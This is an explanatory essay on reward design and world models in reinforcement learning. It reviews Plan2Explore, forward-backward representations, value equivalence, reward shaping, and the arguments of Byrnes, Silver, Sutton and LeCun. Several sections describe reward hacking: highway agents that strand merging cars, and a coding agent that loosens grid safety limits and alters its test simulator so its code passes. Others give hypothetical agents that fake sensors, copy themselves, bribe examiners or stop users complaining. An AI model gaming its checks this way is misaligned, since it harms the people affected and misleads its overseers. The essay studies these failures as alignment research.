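*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduces Plan2Explore, an agent that learns a world model before it is given a task. Alongside the world model, the agent trains five small networks to predict the encoding of the next image. Their predictions differ more in situations where the agent has little experience, and the agent uses the size of that difference as its reward. It uses the world model to plan how to reach situations where the predictions will differ, carries out the plan, adds what it observes to its data and retrains. The reward during this phase is therefore for novelty and doesn't depend on any later task.

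Then the designers supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label its stored experience, trains a new reward predictor on those labels, and trains a new actor and critic inside its existing world model. In the main test, which researchers call "zero-shot", the agent tries the task without collecting more experience.

The team tested Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks with simulated bodies, using images of 64 × 64 pixels as input. They compared it with Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3, which had the task reward from the start. Both had 3.5 million steps of experience. A third agent used the same method as Plan2Explore but gathered its data by acting at random. A perfect score is about 1,000.

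| Task | Plan2Explore | Random data | Dreamer, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 951 | 963 | 970 |
| Run (cheetah) | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Hop (one-legged robot) | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Reach a small target | 67 | 4 | 438 |
| Walk (four-legged robot) | 183 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |

On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score, and Sekar and colleagues say that it "almost matches" the agent with access to rewards. That description fits the cheetah but overstates the result for the four-legged walker, where Plan2Explore reached a fifth of Dreamer's score. Brief training with the real reward narrowed the gap. In a test on eight tasks, Plan2Explore explored for a million steps, trained with the reward for another 150,000, and averaged 644, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had the reward throughout.

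A less well-known experiment in the same paper bears more directly on changing an agent's reward after training. The team trained Dreamer to run forward as a cheetah, then used the data from that training to attempt three new tasks: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The rewards were simple to write. For running backward, the reward was the backward speed divided by 10 meters per second, limited to between 0 and 1. Dreamer did about as badly on the new tasks as an agent with random data, while Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

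Dreamer's problem with backward motion is more likely to come from its training data than from its training objective. The world model learns to reconstruct whole images, so it is not trained to ignore backward motion. But an agent rewarded for running forward spends its time running forward and collects little data on anything else. A reward can therefore limit a world model by influencing where the agent goes.

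### One representation for many rewards

Plan2Explore still has to train a new actor and critic for each reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduces the forward-backward (FB) method to avoid this training. FB learns from experience without rewards, then turns a reward function into a policy by simple arithmetic.

It learns two functions. The backward function $B$ maps each state to a list of numbers. The forward function $F$ takes the current state, an action and a task code $z$, and returns a list of the same length. Training adjusts both functions so that the dot product of $F$'s list and the $B$ list for any state estimates how much the agent will visit that state if it takes the action and then follows the policy for $z$. Together, the two functions are a compressed version of the table of visit weights that covers the policy for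 every task code.

When a reward arrives, the agent multiplies the address of each stored state by the reward there and takes the average. The result is the task code. In every state it then picks the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. If the task is to reach a goal while avoiding certain places, the designers can write the code directly:

$$z = B(\text{goal}) - \lambda \sum_i B(\text{forbidden}_i)$$

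where $\lambda$ sets how bad the forbidden places are. Subtracting an address does the job of putting −10 at B.

Touati and Ollivier tried this on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. The best version of FB matched DQN, a standard algorithm, at reaching goals, the task DQN had trained on (in Ms. Pacman, DQN needed an extra technique to learn at all). FB also avoided forbidden areas that the designers specified only after training, which the goal-trained agents could not do. Touati and Ollivier support this second result with example paths rather than success rates.

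The method loses some information about the reward because it compresses every reward into a short list of numbers. When the list had only 25 numbers, the agent in one maze often stopped right next to its goal. Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." In Ms. Pacman they trained $B$ on the player's position alone, which made learning easier and allowed any reward that depended on position. A penalty that depended on anything else on the screen would have been at least partly lost.

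They also prove that if imperfect training leaves the predicted visits off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the policy falls short of the best one by at most $3\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The average is over the training data, so rare situations hardly affect it. The guarantee also weakens as $R$ grows, so it is weakest for rare disasters with enormous penalties.

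In their 2022 paper, Touati and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 13 tasks in four simulated environments, three sets of stored experience and ten methods besides FB. They compared each method with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that had the task reward and the same stored data. FB reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% on the best data set. The next best method, a form of successor features, reached 74%. FB's 81% isn't comparable with Plan2Explore's 81%, because the tasks and the comparison agents differ. Touati and colleagues call the experiments small-scale and note that none of the environments involved chance.

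#### Limits of the newer agents

Researchers now call such agents "behavioral foundation models", by analogy with the language models that companies train once and adapt to many uses. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes their aim as producing a near-optimal policy for a wide class of rewards without further training. It also describes a common failure in which an agent that learns only to predict its own encoding of the next state ends up with features that no longer distinguish states, so it does poorly on new tasks.

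In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact FB representation needs a list at least as long as the number of possible state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot that moves continuously. With any shorter list, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Even in a test world with three states and three actions, FB had not settled on the right answer after 100,000 training steps.

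The simpler version by Zheng and colleagues learns the visit weights of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then improves on that policy once. It scored 645 against FB's 246 on the four-legged robot, but only 3 on a task with a cube, where another method scored 30. They rewrote all seven methods from scratch because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks. Their main comparison is between zero-shot methods, so it does not measure the gap to agents trained on the task.

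Even when the features are good, the agent has to fit the new reward to them. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the usual fit minimizes the error over all states, which can leave its estimates of high rewards inaccurate and produce a worse policy.

The same averaging could hide a rare harm. Suppose the agent hurts someone in 10 of 1,000 stored visits to B, and the reward is −10 for those visits and 0 for the rest. If the features are identical in all 1,000, the best fit gives every visit to B a reward of −0.1. The short route drops from 8.1 to 8.01, which still beats 7.29, so the agent keeps going through B even though the designers wrote the correct penalty and the arithmetic was correct.

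Two other recent papers identify assumptions behind these agents. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behavioral foundation models adapted to new rewards in a fixed environment but failed across different environments. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot (2026) points out that the standard method needs a data set of states labeled with rewards. If the reward comes directly from a user's reactions, no such data set exists, so the agent has to act to discover what the user likes. Bagot proposes using the agent's existing policies for that exploration.

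### Planning toward a picture

Another group of recent agents keeps the planner but uses no learned reward. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the method, in which the world model trains on recordings of images and actions without reward labels. At test time, someone supplies a picture of the desired result, the encoder turns it into a latent state, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome is as close as possible to that state. Changing the picture changes the task without retraining. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second, coarser model that supplies intermediate goals for the finer one.

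*FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its agent succeeded 99.0% of the time on a navigation task, 92.7% on moving an arm to a target and 88.0% on handling a cube. LeWM, an earlier planner of the same type, scored 89.0%, 88.0% and 70.0%. FIRM-WM's model has only about three million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Both planners are reward-free, so these figures don't measure the gap to an agent trained on each task.

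Experiments with goal pictures show that a world model can be useful for tasks that nobody specified during its training. But a goal picture is a narrow kind of objective, because it shows only how things should look at the end. If the planner scores only the end, what happens on the way doesn't affect the score. For example, a picture of a delivered parcel looks the same whichever route the robot took.

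### When the model drops what the reward ignores

MuZero is the clearest case in which the reward may not be replaceable. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not receive the rules and has to learn a world model. It trains this model to predict actual rewards, estimates of value and the moves that its search preferred. The training does not require the model to reproduce the board or the screen, so the model can drop any detail that does not affect those three predictions.

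Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory behind this. (David Silver was one of them.) A planner values a state by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes next:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi}v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\,\right]$$

where $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ picks, $S'$ is the next state and $v$ is a value function. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation comes out the same in both. They may disagree about everything else.

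The three-stop trip shows how that could go wrong. Suppose that B comes in two versions, one in which the robot passes through an empty spot and one in which it knocks someone over. From A, the robot always knocks someone over. With a reward of 10 at C and no penalty for knocking someone over, both versions of B are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An accurate model predicts that the robot will knock someone over and values the route at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A wrong model predicts the empty spot and also gives 8.1. The two models are value equivalent, so the wrong one produces no error in reward or value that could be used to correct it.

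Now the designers add a reward of −10 for knocking someone over. The version of B where that happens is worth −10 + 9 = −1. With the accurate model, the straight route scores −0.9, so the robot takes the detour, which scores 7.29. The wrong model still predicts an empty spot, so the straight route scores 8.1 and the robot takes it. The reward function is correct and the critic could be perfect, but the planner leaves out the penalty because the model doesn't predict the collision.

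Designers still have a good reason to build value-equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues compared them with models trained to predict every transition accurately, using a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling object and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the model had little capacity. A small model does better if it leaves out irrelevant details, such as the person in the street before the penalty is added.

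#### How much such a model can leave out

A model has less freedom to be wrong as it has to be right for more purposes. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a world has $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, and the model has to give correct answers for $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the dimension of the set of acceptable models is at most

$$|S|\,(|S||A|-mk).$$

With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies, five value functions leave up to 10 × (40 − 20) = 200 dimensions in which the model can differ from reality. With ten value functions there are no such dimensions, so only the true model is acceptable.

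This gives some reason to think that MuZero's model holds more than the minimum. Grimm and colleagues note that it trains on many policies and many functions, and suggest that these may be enough for planning in complex environments. The theory also permits a model to leave things out but doesn't require it to. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), which builds on their work, similarly says that the principle "can be used" to learn models that disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. A large network might keep track of pedestrians by accident, or because it needs them to predict something else.

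An agent rewarded for a firm's profit would need to predict the firm's customers and employees. But it would have no such reason to model a person who suffers without affecting that profit. Its world model might therefore capture the facts about people that affect the reward but represent poorly the ones that a designer would later want to penalize.

### Adding concern for people afterwards

These experiments support the weak conclusion that a capable agent can lack concern for others. Plan2Explore used the same world model to make a simulated cheetah run both forward and backward, so what it had learned did not commit it to either goal. If skill came with a particular goal, researchers could hardly swap rewards this easily. However, the agents are simple, and their mazes and physics simulators contain nobody else whose welfare could matter, so the experiments cannot show whether social skills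 can be separated from motives as easily.

These results are less encouraging for anyone who plans to build a capable agent first and make it care about people later. Byrnes is right that the reward function is a small part of the code, but a new reward can only depend on differences that the agent's model preserves. The agent also needs experience of the relevant situations. Touati and colleagues warn that their methods will not cover tasks too far from the actions in the stored data, and training on one reward can make that data narrow, as the forward-running cheetah shows. An agent that has seen very few injuries will predict them badly, and letting it learn about them by trial and error in a real street would be a bad idea. This lack of experience also makes Bagot's problem worse, because if people's reactions are the only source of the reward, the agent learns that an action hurts someone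 by doing it.

Developers could reduce these problems in advance by keeping the original recordings, so that they can retrain the encoder and world model when the reward changes. They could train the model to reconstruct what it observes, as DreamerV3 does, or to predict many things besides the reward, including how nearby people are faring. They could also add simulated accidents to the training data. These measures use computing power and some of the model's capacity, which may make the agent slightly worse at the task it was built for.

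The reward can be separated from the world model only if the designers plan ahead. They can set how much a person's injury should count against a late parcel after they train the world model, but they have to decide early on that the model must be able to predict injuries.

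## How reward and capability depend on each other

The choice of reward can affect how capable an agent becomes. The forward-running cheetah, for example, learned too little about running backward because its reward never led it to run that way. Capability also affects how good a reward has to be. A reward that works for a clumsy agent may lead a more skillful one to do something its designers never wanted. If both effects are large, designers can't simply build a capable agent and choose its reward later, or write one good reward and reuse it for every later model.

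### When the designer's goal makes a poor reward

If designers want parcels delivered, rewarding deliveries seems the obvious choice. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, show that the obvious choice can be a bad one. They distinguish the designer's objective, which they call fitness by analogy with evolution, from the reward that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function that leads a particular agent to the highest fitness:

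$$r_A^{*}=\underset{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}{\arg\max}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use, $E$ is an environment from the range $P$ that it might face, $h$ is its history in $E$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The best reward function depends on $A$, so two agents with the same task may need different rewards.

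Their main example is a simulated animal on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal gains one point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat, and after a drink its thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. The animal lives for 75,000 steps and has to learn where the food and water are.

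Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one led to the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The obvious reward, positive when the animal has eaten and zero otherwise, did very poorly. A small negative reward for hunger helped, probably because it made untried actions look better than familiar ones. Every reward that did better than this also penalized thirst, although thirst is not part of the designer's objective. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two numbers in the top row. When the penalty was too large, the animal drank so much that it did not eat often enough.

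Given unlimited time, the animal would learn from the food reward alone that it has to drink. With the thirst penalty, it only has to learn where the water is.

The designer's objective can be a terrible reward even for an agent with a world model, which this animal lacked. Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe an example in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can see only when it is on the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other corridors. At every step the bird computes the best plan according to its world model, but the model uses only what the bird observes at that moment, so it cannot represent where the bird has already looked. It keeps predicting worms where the bird once found them, and the bird gets stuck.

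| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, the designer's objective | 1.1 |
| Always 0, so the bird acts at random | 60.5 |
| The best found, mostly for actions the bird has not tried recently | 408.7 |

A bird with no reward ate more than 50 times as many worms as a bird rewarded for eating. The best reward made the bird move on even though its world model kept predicting worms in the wrong places.

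Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such results to the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching a worm never took more than eight steps of planning, and at that depth the designer's reward was as good as any other. With less planning, a reward for novelty often helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning did. They conjecture that an agent without limits would need no reward other than the designer's objective.

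However, a good reward only partly made up for a limitation. In longer runs with the worm hidden, the bird with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, while a bird that kept track of where it had looked ate 0.1153.

Trying thousands of rewards takes a lot of computation, so *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) introduced a way to adjust the reward while the agent runs. A designer still needs a way to measure the objective, which is easy when the objective is the number of worms eaten but much harder when it is people's welfare.

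### Rewards that only speed up learning

An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a task may take a very long time to find it, so engineers often add rewards for progress. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm did this for a simulated cyclist, which learned to ride in circles and collect the progress reward over and over.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designers assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

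$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Without discounting, a move to a higher potential earns a bonus and the move back costs the same amount, so riding in a circle earns nothing. With discounting, the additions over a whole life cancel until only one term remains:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

This total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

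Suppose the parcel robot's designers set the potential at −5 where it starts and 0 where it delivers the parcel. With no discounting, both routes gain 5, so the direct route rises from 8 to 13 and the detour from 5 to 10. The robot may learn to deliver parcels sooner, but it still takes the direct route and knocks the person over.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designers can assume more about the environment. In principle, designers can therefore define the task with a simple reward and put all the guidance for learning into the potential. But *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on added rewards that are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

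The guarantee also limits how much a potential can help. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding a potential affects learning in the same way as changing the agent's initial value estimates. The influence of those estimates fades as the agent learns. The bird in the corridors needed permanent help because the best plan in its faulty world model left it stuck, and a potential would not change which plan was best.

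### Curiosity

A curiosity reward can provide that permanent help. The agent receives it for reaching unfamiliar situations or for learning something, as in Plan2Explore. If the task reward is rare, an agent without curiosity may never reach it, and its planner then has no reward to plan toward.

Many animals seem to have a reward for curiosity. Hungry rats sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that evolution made curiosity rewarding in itself.

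Another experiment used an agent that lived for 20,000 steps in a place with two boxes, which contained food only during the last 10,000. The best reward favored opening boxes even when they were empty. The agent therefore spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and it could eat as soon as the food arrived. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes at that point.

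A curiosity reward, unlike a potential, changes the agent's goal. The bird's best reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating. If the designers later repaired its world model but kept the reward, the bird would probably keep patrolling corridors instead of heading straight for the worm. Plan2Explore avoids this by switching to the task reward after exploring. The bird could not make that switch because the worm kept moving, so the bird had to keep searching all its life.

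These experiments offer some hope that developers might give agents something like kindness for purely commercial reasons. An agent that works among people might serve its owners better with a direct reward for treating people well, just as the thirsty animal did better with a penalty for thirst. But a search for the most profitable reward might instead select one for seeming friendly, which could raise profits as much as a reward for people's welfare. If Sorg and colleagues are right, the advantage of a direct reward would also shrink as the agent got better at predicting the consequences to itself of treating people badly.

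### Whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel that maximizes food, for example, has to recognize nuts, climb trees and remember where it buried its supplies. They expect a powerful learner in a rich environment to develop general intelligence under many different rewards.

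Satinder Singh worked on both this proposal and the experiments with the bird. The two are compatible because the proposal is about powerful learners and the bird is a weak learner.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single score is not enough. People and animals pursue several conflicting objectives, and combining these into one score before training fixes the trade-offs too early. They would give the agent a separate score for each objective, partly because they consider maximizing a single score unsafe.

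Part of this dispute is about which goals can be expressed as a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines precisely when a reward expresses a designer's goal for a separate agent. Roughly, it does so if the designer considers one policy at least as good as another exactly when its expected total reward is at least as high in the long run. But a reward can express a goal perfectly and still be useless for learning to achieve it, as with the bird's original reward, which counted worms, the only thing its designer cared about.

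Byrnes's 2021 reply, "Reward Is Not Enough", is closer to this second problem. He imagines designing the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing. The reward for singing should go up as the song sounds better, so that the bird improves, but the reward for practicing should go up as the song sounds worse, so that the bird practices when it needs to. One signal cannot easily do both, so he would give the part of the brain that controls singing its own reward. A defender of the single reward could answer that the bird would plan to practice because practice leads to better songs later. That is probably true, but it again assumes a very good planner.

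*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how a reward for winning or losing was enough for Go, while developers used additional rewards in other games. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota used a mixture of signals that experts chose. With only a win-or-loss reward, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while partway through training. Sony's racing agent first received a reward for progress around the track, but it learned to follow opponents that were fast enough rather than risk a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking.

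Some rewards probably wouldn't produce general ability, because an agent that can get the maximum reward with one simple trick has no reason to learn anything else. But if Silver and colleagues are right that many other rewards would work, an observer can infer very little from an agent's general ability about whether its reward included anyone's welfare.

### When a stronger agent makes the reward fail

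Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the opposite dependence, how an agent's capability affects how good its reward has to be. They trained agents on a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what the designers want, and then scored them on a "true" reward. The four simulated environments were highway traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Each of the nine proxies gave a consideration the wrong weight, replaced one measure with another, or monitored too small an area.

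"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) varied capability by changing the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In some environments it also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. For five of the nine proxy rewards tested, larger networks earned less true reward, though they generally earned more proxy reward. For four of those five, the agent's behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size.

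The clearest case was a highway where cars join from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight delay to the other traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway drove faster, but it left the people on the ramp stuck.

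Other cases are less convincing as failures, because many governments and patients would prefer the results. In the COVID simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward includes the political damage from acting before people see the danger. In the diabetes case, the larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive.

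Greater capability did not always reduce the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless and safe.

Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of their environments, including some where the agent exploited the difference between the two. A designer who checked the proxy on weak agents could easily have approved it. None of these agents planned with a world model, and network size is only a rough measure of capability. Still, a planner can also find plans that the proxy overrates.

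*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem with a simple formula:

$$r=\alpha q+(1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is what people actually want, $s$ is an irrelevant feature that the reward happens to favor, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the part that is right. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8. A plan with $q=10$ and $s=0$ scores 8. A worthless plan with $q=0$ and $s=100$ scores 20. A weak planner never finds the worthless plan, so the reward works well. A stronger planner finds it and carries it out. The reward and its error are the same in both cases.

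### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a reward would have to convey about human preferences if the agent knew its environment perfectly. They compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One has an untrained network and falls over, doing little harm, while the other is superintelligent and might rearrange the world beyond recognition as it maximizes a random reward. They set a safety threshold between the two robots' levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

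Their main theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about people's true preferences, $r^*$, that the designers' reward, $\hat r$, must contain for average performance to reach the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

- $V$ is the safety threshold.
- $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the average performance of an agent that maximizes a random reward.
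- $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

The bracket roughly measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. Dividing by $p$ accounts for the many alternatives the reward has to cover because the designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. With $V=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. The minimum size of the reward is then 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, if $p$ is one in a billion, and 4,000 bits if $p$ is one in a thousand.

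Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent. They suppose that specifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out some safe outcome may take far less information than describing a particular one in full.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Human preferences are much more regular. Someone who objects to a robot knocking her over on Monday will also object on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the problem remains, but they still assume that knowing the value of one group doesn't help predict the value of another. The theorem therefore shows how a capable agent could need an impractically detailed reward, but it doesn't establish that a real agent would.

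Marklund and colleagues' example of an electricity grid is easier to judge. Designers reward a coding agent for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but a capable agent might find others. Marklund and colleagues compare this with recent reports of AI agents that changed the tests they were supposed to pass.

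They also prove a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want is enough for training on some reward to improve the agent, as long as the agent does not optimize that reward too hard. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original behavior during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. The law does not specify how much optimization is too much, and Pan's highway agents changed so abruptly that increasing it gradually might give little warning. Limiting optimization also sacrifices some of the capability the developers wanted.

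### The separability that survives

Reward and capability are not fully independent, because designers have to choose a reward that suits their agent's limitations and check it again whenever the agent improves. But an agent's capability does not determine its goals. The larger highway networks were more skillful than the small ones, and their extra skill left people stranded on a ramp.

As agents improve, the choice of reward probably matters less for how much they can do and more for how they affect people. If Sorg and colleagues are right, a stronger agent needs less help from its reward to learn, so designers could train it on a wider range of objectives. It would also find more plans that score well but that nobody wants.

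## Writing a reward function as a technical problem

A company could have an excellent planner, and staff who all agree that it must not hurt anyone, but still not know how to write a reward function for it. This is Byrnes's technical alignment problem, so he concentrates on cases where nobody disputes what an AI should want. People disagree about how an AI should weigh privacy against security, but hardly anyone thinks it should wait for a good opportunity to murder its programmers. Byrnes claims that nobody knows what code would reliably prevent even that behavior.

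Reward design overlaps with the choice of values. For a delivery robot, someone has to decide how many late parcels are as bad as a broken leg, and that decision becomes a number in the code. Technical limits can also restrict the choice. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects designers to compromise between the goal they want and the goals they know how to produce. But agreeing on values would not solve the technical problem. A parliament could pass a detailed law on delivery robots before anyone knew how to make a robot care about obeying it.

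Byrnes's main worry about existing proposals is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. (He also worries that an agent may learn a goal that differs from its reward.)

### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Developers often train language models on the judgments of people who read an answer before anyone has acted on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that such a model cannot discover a strategy that its judges underrate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. A model that writes a cake recipe, for example, would earn its reward when somebody eats the cake and reports that it tastes good. They also list exam results, profit and energy consumption as possible signals.

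They accept that a single signal would not be enough to steer a general-purpose assistant, so they sketch a reward that changes with the user's goal:

1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns one number, the reward. For fitness, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.
3. The agent learns and plans to increase that number.
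4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and the training procedure uses her feedback to adjust the network, which may then pick other signals or weigh them differently.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization. They give no formula, but a simple version would be

$$r_w(s)=\sum_i w_i\,m_i(s),\qquad w^{*}=\underset{w}{\arg\max}\;U(\pi_w)$$

where $m_i$ is a measured signal such as heart rate, $w_i$ is its weight, $\pi_w$ is the policy that the agent learns from those weights, and $U$ is the user's feedback on that policy. The lower level trains the agent on measurements, which are plentiful. The upper level needs only occasional feedback, so a little human data can direct a lot of learning.

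Silver and Sutton also consider a reward that can change a safety feature. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, its reward could change before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody exploits them. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

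Byrnes responds by asking what would maximize each reward. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise under threat of death. An agent with five years to raise someone's Spanish exam result could copy itself to earn or steal money, in case money turned out to be useful, and then bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to extract expressions of satisfaction from the user.

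*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the upper level doesn't help. It describes a system that sets the weights on 100 signals according to a user's presses on a "good" and a "bad" button. It calls the set of possible weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every one is dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them is no use.

His examples make this plausible but don't prove it. Most involve exploiting one signal at a time, and a mixture would be harder to cheat because shaking the tracker does not improve the user's resting heart rate. An agent that controlled all the sensors could fake the whole mixture, but that takes more skill. The proposal might therefore work well for weak agents but fail for strong ones. The upper level has a similar limit, because it can correct the weights only while the user is free to complain and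 the agent cannot interfere with her complaint.

Silver had already partly addressed this problem on DeepMind's podcast, where he described a system whose overall goal is human well-being and which changes course when it detects distress. He also said that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. Byrnes objects that Silver cannot assume a goal of supporting well-being, because the reward function is supposed to produce that goal. He asks Silver to write the function down, at least in pseudocode.

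Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and in a later interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called the reward function "arbitrary". For chess it would be winning, for a squirrel it might involve nuts, and he would add something for understanding the environment better. This fits the separability claim but gives no guidance on how to write a reward for treating people well. Sutton may also have a different goal from Byrnes. According to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. If he hopes for that, he has less use for a reward that keeps them obedient.

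Andrew Barto, who shared the Turing Award with Sutton, hopes reinforcement learning can lead an AI to adopt its users' values. But he says in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, "I don't have a prescription for it."

### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that minimizes a cost, which is the same as maximizing a reward with the sign reversed. The cost has two parts. The programmers hard-wire an intrinsic cost, which measures the agent's present discomfort and which training cannot alter. A trainable critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a situation. The total is

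$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

where each $\mathrm{IC}_i$ is a built-in drive, each $\mathrm{TC}_j$ is a learned prediction, and another part of the agent, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task.

The agent plans with its world model and corrects its critic much as other model-based agents do. LeCun suggests that its built-in drives could include a low cost when it perceives joy in nearby humans, to motivate empathy. In later talks, he calls the approach "objective-driven AI" and adds guardrail costs, which apply to every task.

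In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes grants that LeCun's design might lead to kind and controllable AI. He thinks this depends on solving a hard, unsolved problem centered on the intrinsic cost.

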